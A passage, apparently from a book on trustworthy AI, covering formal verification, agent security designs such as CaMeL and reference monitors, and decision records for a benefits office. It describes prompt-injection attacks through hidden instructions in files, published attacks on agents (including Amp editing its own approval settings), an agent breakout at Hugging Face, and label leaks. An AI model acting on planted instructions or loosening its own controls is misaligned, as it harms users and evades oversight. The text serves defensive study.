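*Building Trustworthy AI* (Al Machot, Horsch and Ullah, 2024) describes TranspNet, a design that combines several of these components. The system retrieves documents, and the model writes its answer as short triples, such as a patient, a relation and a symptom. Software matches the terms to an ontology, a formal vocabulary for the field, and a solver then tests the triples against logical rules. The paper describes uses in medicine and battery design but reports no measurements. The matching relies partly on similar spelling and word vectors, so the exact solver works on terms that were matched approximately.

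### Checking answers against a written policy

According to *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), the most common way to make a model judge cases by a policy is to put the policy in the prompt. The model then both reads the rule and applies it. Engineers can instead translate the policy into a program or logic, so that ordinary software applies it.

Amazon sells a product of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a language model translates a policy document into formal rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers, and each rule has a plain-language version beside it. The income rule would look roughly like this:

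```
(= limit (+ 1400 (* 400 children)))
(= eligible (<= income limit))
```

When the assistant drafts an answer, a language model translates the draft's claims into the same variables, and a solver tests them against the rules. Suppose the draft says that the applicant has one child, earns 1,750 euros and is not eligible. The solver finds that the rules and these three claims cannot all be true, so the check fails. If the draft instead says that she is eligible, the solver finds that this cannot be false given the rules and the other two claims, which proves it. If the draft leaves out the number of children, she could be eligible or not, and the check can report that a fact is missing, whereas a language model might guess.

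When Amazon opened the service to all customers in August 2025, it advertised a verification accuracy of up to 99 percent, which is the vendor's own best-case figure. It measures how well the service judges whether a statement agrees with the encoded policy, so it does not cover a false fact in the applicant's file or an error in the policy itself. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were wrong. If 5 percent are wrong, a checker that accepts everything is 95 percent accurate. A checker with 99 percent accuracy misjudges 100 of 10,000 answers, and if all 100 are wrong answers that it accepts, it has missed a fifth of the 500 errors.

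### When the solver receives the wrong facts

With the right facts, the rule gives the right decision:

$$1{,}750\le1{,}400+400\times1=1{,}800$$

Suppose the model overlooks the child's birth certificate and extracts zero children. The limit is then 1,400 euros, and the solver correctly derives that the applicant is not eligible. The verifier detects no error, so there is no retry and the applicant is wrongly refused. The hidden instruction in her file cannot change the formula, but it could have a similar effect by leading the model to report an income of 2,750 euros.

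*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) gives an example of this kind of failure from ordinary software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that caused about 8.5 million Windows computers to fail. The company had validated the program months earlier, but the new file counted as data.

The weak point has therefore moved from reasoning to extraction and translation, where measured error rates can be high. In the SECURE tests of 2024, ChatGPT-4 misjudged about one in eight statements even when given the right vulnerability record. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied the rules that decide who may open which files in cloud systems. They found that language models explain such rules fluently but cannot reason about them precisely enough, even when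 the specification is the model's own explanation. In their user study, people reviewing a policy change got the hardest part right only 39 percent of the time. An office that lets a model translate its rules therefore cannot assume that staff will notice mistakes by reading the result.

With a tool that Vatsa and colleagues built, the figure rose to 93 percent. The tool first works out formally which requests a policy allows. A language model then simplifies the description, and the tool measures how closely the simplified version matches the original. If the match falls below a set threshold, the reviewer sees the formal version instead. Errors fell from 61 to 7 percent on one difficult sub-task, but the result suggests that translating rules back into language people can check is as important as translating them into logic.

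In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) try to make the translation itself more reliable. They work with a logic for statements about time, such as "the alarm must stay on until someone resets it". Fixed templates translate such sentences reliably but cover few of them. Neural networks can handle more, but without a guarantee that the translation is correct. Quansah and Bonnah train a network to produce an intermediate form, which software then converts into logic without changing its structure. During training, they reward the network when a verifier accepts the result. The network still has to learn the step from English to the intermediate form, so a well-formed formula can differ in meaning from the original sentence.

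*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) acknowledges this limit in checking computer programs. An AI agent proposes intermediate steps and a verifier tests each one, so bad proposals cannot lead to a false proof. But the workflow first translates the program and the developer's intentions into the verifier's language, and nobody has formally proved all those translations correct. The paper therefore does not call the whole process end-to-end formal verification.

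The benefits office can use the solver to find the cases where an extraction error would change the decision. If the model extracts each of two values correctly 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 199 of 10,000 files contain at least one wrong value. Most of these errors do not change the decision. For example, missing an only child changes it only when the income is between 1,400 and 1,800 euros. The software can recalculate each case with one child more and one child fewer, and flag it for a clerk to confirm the number if the result changes. In the applicant's case, with zero children extracted, adding one changes the result from refusal to approval, so a clerk would check her file.

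### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics offers the strongest verifiers, and models now produce proofs faster than people can read them. OpenAI submitted answers to ten research problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. If a proof is written in Lean, the software checks each step, so experts don't have to.

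In August, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten problems that had been open for at least ten years, and published the proofs in Lean. According to Quartz (2026), the files contain no instance of "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts, which it had helped to prepare.

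OpenAI checked a much larger release less thoroughly. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative as saying that about half of the results had appeared without full verification, though the two figures may count different things.

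OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that were not verified in Lean. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that its writer asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and the model called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination", meaning a false proof. An answer like this can give an expert a reason to check a proof more closely, but it cannot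 establish whether the proof is correct.

Even when a Lean proof is complete, someone still has to check that it matches the written proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for the motion of fluids, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but Lean has not checked the written proof that mathematicians read to understand it.

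Later in October, OpenAI announced three more results, which Lean had confirmed, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca*. One is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, exists in a strict mathematical sense. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists is convinced that it is correct. Lean can establish that a formal statement follows from its definitions, but the physicists still have to judge whether those definitions describe the theory they use.

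### Questions without a formal specification

Mathematicians agree on what a proof is, but for many office questions nobody has written down what makes an answer correct, and sometimes nobody could. Examples include whether an applicant had a good reason for missing a deadline, whether two people who share a flat live as a couple, whether a payslip is genuine, and whether a refusal letter is considerate enough. A solver can apply a definition of "good reason" once someone has written one, but writing the definition settles much of the dispute.

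Shaw describes several gaps between a human need and working software. People express the need as a requirement, engineers turn the requirement into a specification, and programmers turn the specification into code. Formal methods can compare the code with the specification. Whether the requirement captures the need depends on experience, customs and expectations that people often don't write down. She advises engineers to decide how much confidence they need in each important property, since proof is often impossible or not worth the effort.

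Designers of hybrid systems accept this limit in different ways. LLM-Modulo leaves matters of style and preference to soft critics, which give no guarantee. For questions with no objectively right answer, such as which college to attend, Lenat and Marcus want a program to list arguments for and against each option. Al Machot and colleagues warn that strict rules may hinder creative work.

An office can be tempted to replace a hard question with one that a program can check, such as how many children are registered at the applicant's address. If the applicant's only child lives with her every other week but is registered with the father, the count is zero and the solver derives a refusal. If the child were counted, it would derive an approval. Both derivations are valid, and a person has to decide whether the child counts under the law.

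## Permissions and isolation: limiting what the model can do

The instruction hidden in the applicant's file may trigger an action instead of a wrong answer. If it makes the assistant email her documents to an outside address, the email is sent before any verifier or clerk sees a draft. Software can prevent this without judging the text, by checking every action the model requests and refusing those the office has not permitted.

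### Security with an untrusted component

A phone can run apps written by strangers and stay reasonably secure because an app cannot read another app's files directly. It has to request access from the operating system, which checks the app's permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model like one of these apps.

The *trusted computing base* (TCB) is everything that has to work correctly for the security of the whole to hold. On a phone, the operating system belongs to it and the apps do not. In an LLM product, it includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the written policy and the reference monitor, the code that permits or refuses each action. The model stays outside, so the security argument assumes nothing about its goals or its resistance to manipulation. The paper even treats the model as a possible attacker of the TCB. Four principles describe what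 the TCB has to achieve:

- **Least privilege:** each component gets only the permissions its task requires. The benefits assistant can open one applicant's file, not the whole archive.
- **Complete mediation:** every request passes through the monitor. If the monitor checks outgoing emails but not the web addresses that a page loads automatically, data can leave through the addresses.
- **Tamper resistance:** the model cannot change the monitor or the policy. An assistant that can edit its own list of permitted commands has no real limits.
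- **Secure information flow:** rules govern where data may go after the model has legitimately read it. The assistant may read a payslip and write to a clerk, but may not send the payslip to a stranger.

The monitor should not itself be a language model. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, a longer forerunner of the position paper, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker can search for the 1 percent of forbidden requests that a 99 percent reliable monitor lets through. They compare relying on such a monitor to building memory protection on a processor that only usually refuses to run data as code.

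### Eleven attacks on real products

The position paper considers an attacker who controls some of the web pages, documents, code or tool outputs that an agent reads. The attacker cannot see inside the model and has not already broken into the trusted computing base. The paper sorts eleven published attacks by the principles they violated and adds a fifth principle, that a design must allow for human error.

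| Principle | Attacks | One of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | A text file uploaded to DeepSeek's chat service led to code that stole the user's login token |
| Least privilege | 6 | The coding agent Devin put its entire file system on the public internet |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed hidden control codes from the model to the user's terminal |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | The coding agent Amp edited its own settings so that new commands ran without approval |
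| Allowing for human error | 2 | A web page led an agent to paste a secretly copied command into a terminal |

These counts come from the paper's overview, and its descriptions of two attacks list further violations. Ten of the eleven come from write-ups by one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who co-authored the forerunner. They show how particular products failed, but not how common each flaw is.

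The paper also makes its analysis in hindsight, without rebuilding the products and repeating the attacks. It concedes that the obvious remedy falls short in several cases. Nobody can list every safe web address in advance, and a user who has to confirm every page an agent opens may lack the patience or knowledge to judge each request.

### Two objections

The paper argues that even robust models need outside controls, because a request in ordinary language does not state exactly what it authorises, and a small change in the input can still produce a forbidden action. A monitor checks the action regardless of how the model interpreted the request. Some developers expect robust models to make such controls unnecessary, and the paper accepts that better models stop many attacks and that outside controls cost money, slow the system and make it less useful. Its argument is persuasive for payments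 and confidential files, but less so where an occasional wrong action does little harm.

Other critics expect a sufficiently capable model to find a way out of any isolated environment. Isolation did fail in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The paper answers that explicit policies still have three advantages: people can read the rules behind a refusal, engineers can compare the rules and the enforcing software with a specification, and narrowing a policy never permits something it previously forbade. But the last advantage depends on enforcement working correctly, which is what the critics doubt. The paper acknowledges that such enforcement is difficult to build and test, especially when it relies on large, general-purpose services.

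### Turning a request into a policy

An app's developer can decide once which permissions the app needs, but an agent gets a new task with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a website for managing programming projects, and an issue is a reported problem or task. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions. Software could clear the agent's context and derive a new set, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

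*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the general problem of translating a user's request into a policy as unsolved. A correct policy would match the user's words for every action in every situation the agent can reach. But "do not share sensitive data" does not define "sensitive", and any program that compares ordinary language with formal rules can itself be wrong. A language model can draft the policy, but nobody can prove that the draft matches the request. The paper suggests giving key terms fixed meanings, restricting the language people use to state policies, and limiting how far a translation may depart from its source, but presents each as an open research problem.

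The rules also have to refer to something the software can recognise. A rule about mouse clicks is of little use, because the same click can open a page or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages a browser sends to websites, where the two actions can be told apart.

The benefits office has an easier task than the designer of a general assistant. Its assistant does the same job every day, so officials can write one policy by hand. The assistant may read the current applicant's uploads and the office's rules and save a draft in her case, but it may not send anything.

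### Labels that travel with the data

Permission to read a file does not settle what may happen to its contents. Information-flow control therefore attaches labels to data and updates them as a program uses it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. If a program computes z from x and y, the label of z combines theirs:

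$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y$$

A result that combines two inputs is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. Suppose the clerk and the applicant may read the applicant's payslip, while the clerk and a supervisor may read an internal note. Only the clerk may then read a summary of both.

The monitor compares these labels with the policy before each tool call. Kolluri and colleagues find that two rules are enough in most practical settings. The first allows an action with consequences if only trusted data led to it, and the second allows data to be sent out if every recipient is allowed to read it.

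Such labels are hard to use with language models because a model mixes everything in its context window, so software has to assume that each output depends on all of it. After the assistant has read one letter from an applicant, everything it writes is untrusted, and under the first rule it can't do anything of consequence. Designers avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models in this way in 2023.

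### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines Willison's division with labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A *privileged model* receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It does not read the untrusted documents.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
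3. Where the plan needs a fact from a document, the interpreter gives the document to a *quarantined model*. This model has no tools and returns a value in a prescribed form, such as a number or an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the value in a variable, with labels for where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before a tool runs, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

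For the applicant's case, the plan might be:

```
papers = read_uploads(case)
income = extract("monthly income", papers, Number)
children = extract("number of children", papers, Number)
limit = 1400 + 400 * children
save_draft(case, income <= limit)
```

The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, in the two lines of the plan that extract a number. The instruction cannot add a line that sends an email, because the privileged model wrote the plan before any model read her file.

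Labels are still necessary, because a correct plan can receive a corrupted value. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to send the decision to the address in the applicant's letter, and someone has planted a different address there. The plan is what the clerk wanted, but the address is labeled as coming from an untrusted source, so the policy function can stop the email.

### What the protection costs

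CaMeL's main test was AgentDojo, whose 97 harmless tasks cover banking, workplace messaging, travel, and office work such as email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67 percent. Later groups reran CaMeL and mostly got lower figures. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested it on the banking tasks, while *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) compared it with their own systems in all four areas.

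| Rerun of CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | Not tested |
| *Kairos*, GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking only | 37.5% | None in completed runs |
| *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |

*AgentSys* (2026), which also presents a competing design, reports that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed less than half as many harmless tasks as an unprotected agent. People who test a rival's system have little reason to get the best out of it, so the exact figures deserve caution. Nikolaou and colleagues build on CaMeL instead of competing with it, and their result is the highest of the reruns. In 22 of their 97 tasks, the plan would have failed under both CaMeL and their extension because the model had misunderstood or mishandled the task, so the policies did not cause those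 failures.

Garby and colleagues measured the policies' effect more directly by switching them off. The share of harmless banking tasks that CaMeL completed then rose from 37.5 to 66.7 percent with GPT-5.2, and from 37.5 to 70.8 percent with MiMo-v2.5.

Switching the policies off let few additional attacks succeed in this test. Across both models, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without policies and none of 588 with them. In two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan would normally never call, so separating the models was usually enough. The policies may be worth their drawbacks despite these figures, because the attacks were written in advance. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on corrupting values that the plan does use.

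Many of the lost tasks require the agent to do what an untrusted document says. If a user asks it to pay the bill in a file, a strict policy forbids the payment because the account number comes from the file. The test counts this refusal as a failure, although an office might prefer it.

An attack success rate of zero is therefore easy to achieve if task completion is ignored. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a filter that restricts an agent's tools. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25 percent of its tasks, compared with 86.6 percent when unprotected. With the paper's own monitor, the agent completed 79.7 percent of its tasks, and 0.5 percent of attacks succeeded. The monitor also had a gap that did not show up in its score. It checked fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but the email tool's fields were named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so mediation was incomplete.

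### Successors to CaMeL

Designers have since tried to recover the lost tasks. Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model look at an untrusted value if it needs to, but the labels then restrict what the model may do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports a "modest loss in utility".

Kolluri and colleagues propose comparing such systems by how often they need a person's approval. Many products ask before every consequential action, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent of this kind finished 24.3 percent of the AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, FIDES finished 50.1 percent, and Prudentia, the researchers' own agent, finished 59.1 percent. Prudentia has access to the policies when it plans. It can also ask the user to *endorse* a document, or declare it trusted. If an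 email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Endorsement also makes a careless click more dangerous, because a planted instruction in an endorsed email counts as trusted too.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the plan runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a diagram of possible steps, and a program called a model checker tests every path through it. This allows rules about order, such as

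$$\text{always}\,(\text{isolate computer}\Rightarrow\text{approval already given})$$

If a path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path and the privileged model revises the plan. No tool has run yet, so there is nothing to undo. CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo this way. The others depend partly on facts that only appear later, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. CaMeLoT also caught all seven unsafe plans in a computer-security scenario, where a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the scenario was built around rules that CaMeL cannot naturally express.

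CaMeL has no proof that its labels catch every leak, and Garby and colleagues found some that they miss. Suppose a planted program tries to reveal whether an account balance exceeds a certain amount. If it tries to send an email only when the balance is above that amount, CaMeL blocks the email. But the program can instead change a variable in one branch and leave it alone in the other. CaMeL updates the variable's label only if the branch that changes it runs. If the other branch runs, the variable is still labelled public, even though its unchanged value reveals which branch ran and therefore whether the balance exceeds the amount. Tallam and Miller add that a secret can leak through the number of times a loop runs, an error message or the time a program takes.

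Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language and proved in Lean that its labels guarantee noninterference, which means that changing secret data cannot change what an outsider sees, apart from whether the program finishes. The same holds for untrusted data and trusted results, unless the program contains an explicit endorsement. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75 percent of the harmless banking tasks. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

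Both failures occurred because the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent had endorsed the file's contents, as the task required. Labels could not reveal the forgery because they record only where a bill came from. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind, which CaMeL's threat model excluded.

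### The defense trilemma

A monitor can refuse an action. Some products instead use a wrapper that rewrites suspicious prompts before the model reads them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that one class of these wrappers can never be perfect.

They give each prompt x a score f(x) for how far the model's response departs from acceptable behaviour. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper D turns x into a new prompt D(x), and it cannot have all three of these properties:

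- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged: D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- It is complete, so every rewritten prompt is safe: f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

A series of prompts whose scores rise gradually past a threshold of 0.5 shows why. The wrapper leaves prompts that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave unchanged the prompt they approach, which scores exactly 0.5. That prompt is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete. The argument assumes that the space of prompts has no gaps and both safe and unsafe prompts exist.

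A prompt exactly at the threshold may do little harm, but Bhatt and colleagues show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through if the score rises steeply enough compared with how much the wrapper can lower it. They checked the theory in Lean, but that does not establish that its assumptions fit real products, where text consists of separate tokens and a rewriting program can treat two nearly identical prompts quite differently.

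The corresponding result for a finite set of prompts is that a complete wrapper must turn at least two prompts into the same one. This is hardly a defect if one of them was an attack, though investigators would need a copy of the original prompt.

The paper's theorem does not cover safety training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists and other defences that make abrupt distinctions, output filters, combinations of defences, adjustable thresholds, human review, or systems that may reject a prompt. In a simulation based on GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses, a rewriting rule that jumped between prompts reduced the number of unsafe points on the map from 66 to none. The trilemma is therefore a reason not to rely on a smooth rewriting filter as the only safeguard, but it is not an argument against surrounding systems in general. It does not apply to a reference monitor, because a monitor decides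 whether to allow actions and can refuse them.

### A permitted action with a false number

With a plan like the one above, the hidden instruction cannot get the applicant's file sent to an outside address. No line of the plan sends anything, and the office's policy would block the call if one did. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return a false income of 2,750 euros, which the interpreter would use just as a solver would. The plan and the policy don't prevent this, because the value is a number, as the plan requires, and saving the resulting refusal is permitted.

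Many hiring programs also sort a CV into fields first, which is why invented qualifications could work better than planted instructions in the CV study that Barach cites. A planted instruction can also bypass the software if a person follows it. Tallam and Miller warn that CaMeL does not inspect the final text it shows users, so a summary could repeat a planted request to forward the file, and a clerk might forward it.

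The income figure is correctly labeled as coming from the applicant's uploads. A policy that barred decisions based on such figures would stop every application, since nearly all the facts come from uploads. The office could compare the income with a source that applicants cannot edit, or have a clerk confirm each figure, which would lose much of the time the assistant was meant to save. Kolluri and colleagues state that information-flow control can replace human approval as a protection against attackers, but not against a model that hallucinates or misreads. The guarantee covers the system's actions, not the accuracy of the figures behind them.

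## Decision records: explaining what the whole system did

The software that checks labels and permissions can also record what it decided, which values it used and where they came from. An office can use this decision record to explain a case without studying the network's weights.

Suppose another applicant also has one child but earns 1,850 euros a month. Her payslip is a poor scan, and the model reads her income as 1,580 euros. The rule engine therefore proposes approval. A clerk notices the error and corrects the figure, and the office refuses her application.

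### What the record has to hold

| Entry | Content in her case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Version 3.2, temperature 0 | Why might the same file have had a different result last month? |
| Prompt | The full text sent to the model, including her uploads | Why did the model do this task with these documents? |
| Retrieved passages and their versions | Income rule in force since 1 January | Why this year's limit and not last year's? |
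| Extracted facts and their sources | Income 1,580 (payslip); one child (birth certificate) | Why did the draft use these figures? |
| Rule applied | Income ≤ 1,400 + 400 × children; result: eligible | Why did the draft propose an approval? |
| Checks | Result changes with no child, so file sent to a clerk | Why did a person look at this case? |
| Actions permitted or refused | Read uploads and save draft: permitted; no other requests | Why did her documents stay in the office? |
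| Human's change | Child confirmed; income corrected to 1,850; rule run again; result: not eligible | Why does the decision differ from the draft? |

The software that carries out each step has to write that step's entry in the decision record. If the model wrote the record afterwards, it would be just another stated reason, which may be unfaithful. An interpreter like CaMeL's already has much of the information needed, because it stores each value with a label for its source.

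Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for LLM applications. They describe recording the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration and uncertainty for each output, and they treat records of human review separately. They found no standard format for these records. An office that buys from two vendors may therefore get records that are hard to compare.

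A link to the income rule is not enough, because someone may later edit or delete the page. In *Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination*, Ibáñez, Kirrane and colleagues (2023) raised this problem for systems that combine models with structured data. They called for tracking every data source behind an output and asked whether reasoning can still be repeated if a dataset changes or disappears.

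The office also needs to keep the documents that the model did not select, because otherwise nobody could find one that it overlooked. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency. LLMs helped to trace themes through a family's case but could not correctly identify which casenotes contained information about the family's goals, especially in complex cases.

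A complete record contains payslips and birth certificates, so it is sensitive. Chaturvedi and colleagues list this conflict between traceability and privacy as one of five tensions that none of the rules and standards they surveyed resolves. The office can restrict access and set a deletion date, but it loses its evidence if it deletes the record before the appeal period ends.

### A counterfactual explanation for the applicant

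A counterfactual explanation shows which facts led to a result and how changing them, with everything else the same, would have led to a different one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000.

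The benefits office can calculate its counterfactual from the corrected income and the rule in the record:

$$1{,}850>1{,}400+400\times1=1{,}800$$

Its letter could read:

> We refused your application because your monthly income is 1,850 euros and the limit for a person with one child is 1,800 euros. You would have qualified with an income of 1,800 euros or less.

Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what would have to change for a better result. The applicant now knows that her income was 50 euros over the limit. If 100 euros of her pay was a one-off bonus that the office should not have counted, she has grounds for appeal. If she works fewer hours next month and her income falls below the limit, she can apply again.

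An ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, describing what Wachter and colleagues call the "closest possible world". They add that several explanations may be more helpful than the closest one, partly because people can change some facts more easily than others. For example, the applicant's limit would have been 2,200 euros if she had two children. This is useless as advice, but it matters if the office missed a second child.

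The calculation is exact because a written rule produced the decision. If a model alone had decided, the office would have to run her file again with an income of 1,800 euros. The model might approve it in only 14 of 20 runs, and then the office could not truthfully tell her that she would have qualified.

### What the record leaves unexplained

The record shows that the model misread 1,850 on a payslip as 1,580, but not why. Chaturvedi and colleagues make the related point that "a log records production without establishing correctness". They object that logs, filters and similar controls work on the surface of an output, not on the reasoning behind it.

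An experiment on refund requests illustrates how much an investigator can learn from a record. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a written policy, a request and three similar past cases, then changed only the decisions recorded for those cases. They used 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases. One customer wanted a refund for a game after three hours of play, but the policy guaranteed refunds only under two hours. The model approved this request in none of six runs when the past cases were marked "deny" and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve".

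Across the 65 requests, switching the recorded decisions raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, the model approved requests 26.2 points less often beside past cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that a request may look weaker beside stronger ones. This drop was about the same size for requests that human annotators would have approved as for those they would have denied, so it was not just a harmless correction of undeserved approvals.

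An investigator can repeat this test on a disputed decision only if the record lists the three past cases, because otherwise they wouldn't know what to change. The test can show that the past decisions influenced the result, but why the facts push the other way remains a guess. The effects may be smaller for clear-cut requests, since the study chose close calls.

Whether this gap matters depends on who is asking. Wachter and colleagues argue that none of their three aims requires an explanation of a system's internal logic. They are right about decisions based on a few figures. Suppose the model misses the child of the applicant who earns 1,750 euros, and the office refuses her. The refusal letter would state that she has no children and would have qualified with an income of 1,400 euros or less. She can see the mistake and send the birth certificate again without knowing why the model overlooked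 it. But if the model judges that she had no good reason for missing a deadline, the record contains only her own letter and the model's verdict. It gives no reasons she could dispute, so a person should make that judgement and explain it.

An auditor can find patterns in the model's errors without looking inside the network. If clerks corrected 30 of 1,000 handwritten payslips but only 5 of 1,000 printed ones, the office knows that the model is weaker on handwritten payslips. These counts omit the errors that clerks missed, so the auditor also has to compare a random sample of records with the original documents.

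The gap matters most to the engineer who has to stop the model from misreading other payslips. She can try a sharper scan or a different layout and see when the error disappears, which often narrows down the cause. If that isn't enough, she may need to study the network's activations. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes transparency as a relation between information and its audience. In its example, an engineer can learn something from the probabilities of individual tokens, but they mean nothing to a compliance officer who has to certify that a model does not invent medical claims.

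### Running the same file again

An investigator who reruns a file may get a different answer even if nothing in it has changed. Sampling is one cause, and the office can remove it by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Outputs can still differ, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0\qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

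In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why the order changes. A server processes requests from many users in a batch, and the batch size affects how the processor divides up its additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher, and all the text after that token may then differ too.

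The company asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

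LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running LLMs, adopted this method. The method can slow down a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, output for the whole batch fell by 56 percent. The paper suggests this slowdown may be why companies use deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification.

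*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the slowdown by keeping the fast calculations and fixing the batch size instead. It reads each prompt separately, then generates answers in batches of constant size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. Its throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of the earlier deterministic method. With only one active request, however, a large fixed batch makes it slower than that method.

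The direct test of CoRun produced identical outputs for 32 prompts on each of three large models, but each answer had at most 8 tokens. The Feynman texts diverged only at token 103, so such a short test could easily miss a difference. Stronger support comes from a proof that the output does not depend on other users' requests, provided that the individual calculations behave as the researchers verified. The guarantee holds only with the same model weights, settings, hardware and software. An office relying on it two years later would need all of these, and the vendor may have retired the model by then.

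*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference in principle and regards variation as essential to how these models work. Both kinds of run are useful to an investigator, because a deterministic run can reproduce what happened and 20 sampled runs show how close the model was to giving a different answer. Either way, the office should store the model's original output and extracted values so that it can explain the decision even if it can never repeat the run. The comparison of 1,850 with 1,800 will give the same result on any computer.

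### How well people review AI drafts

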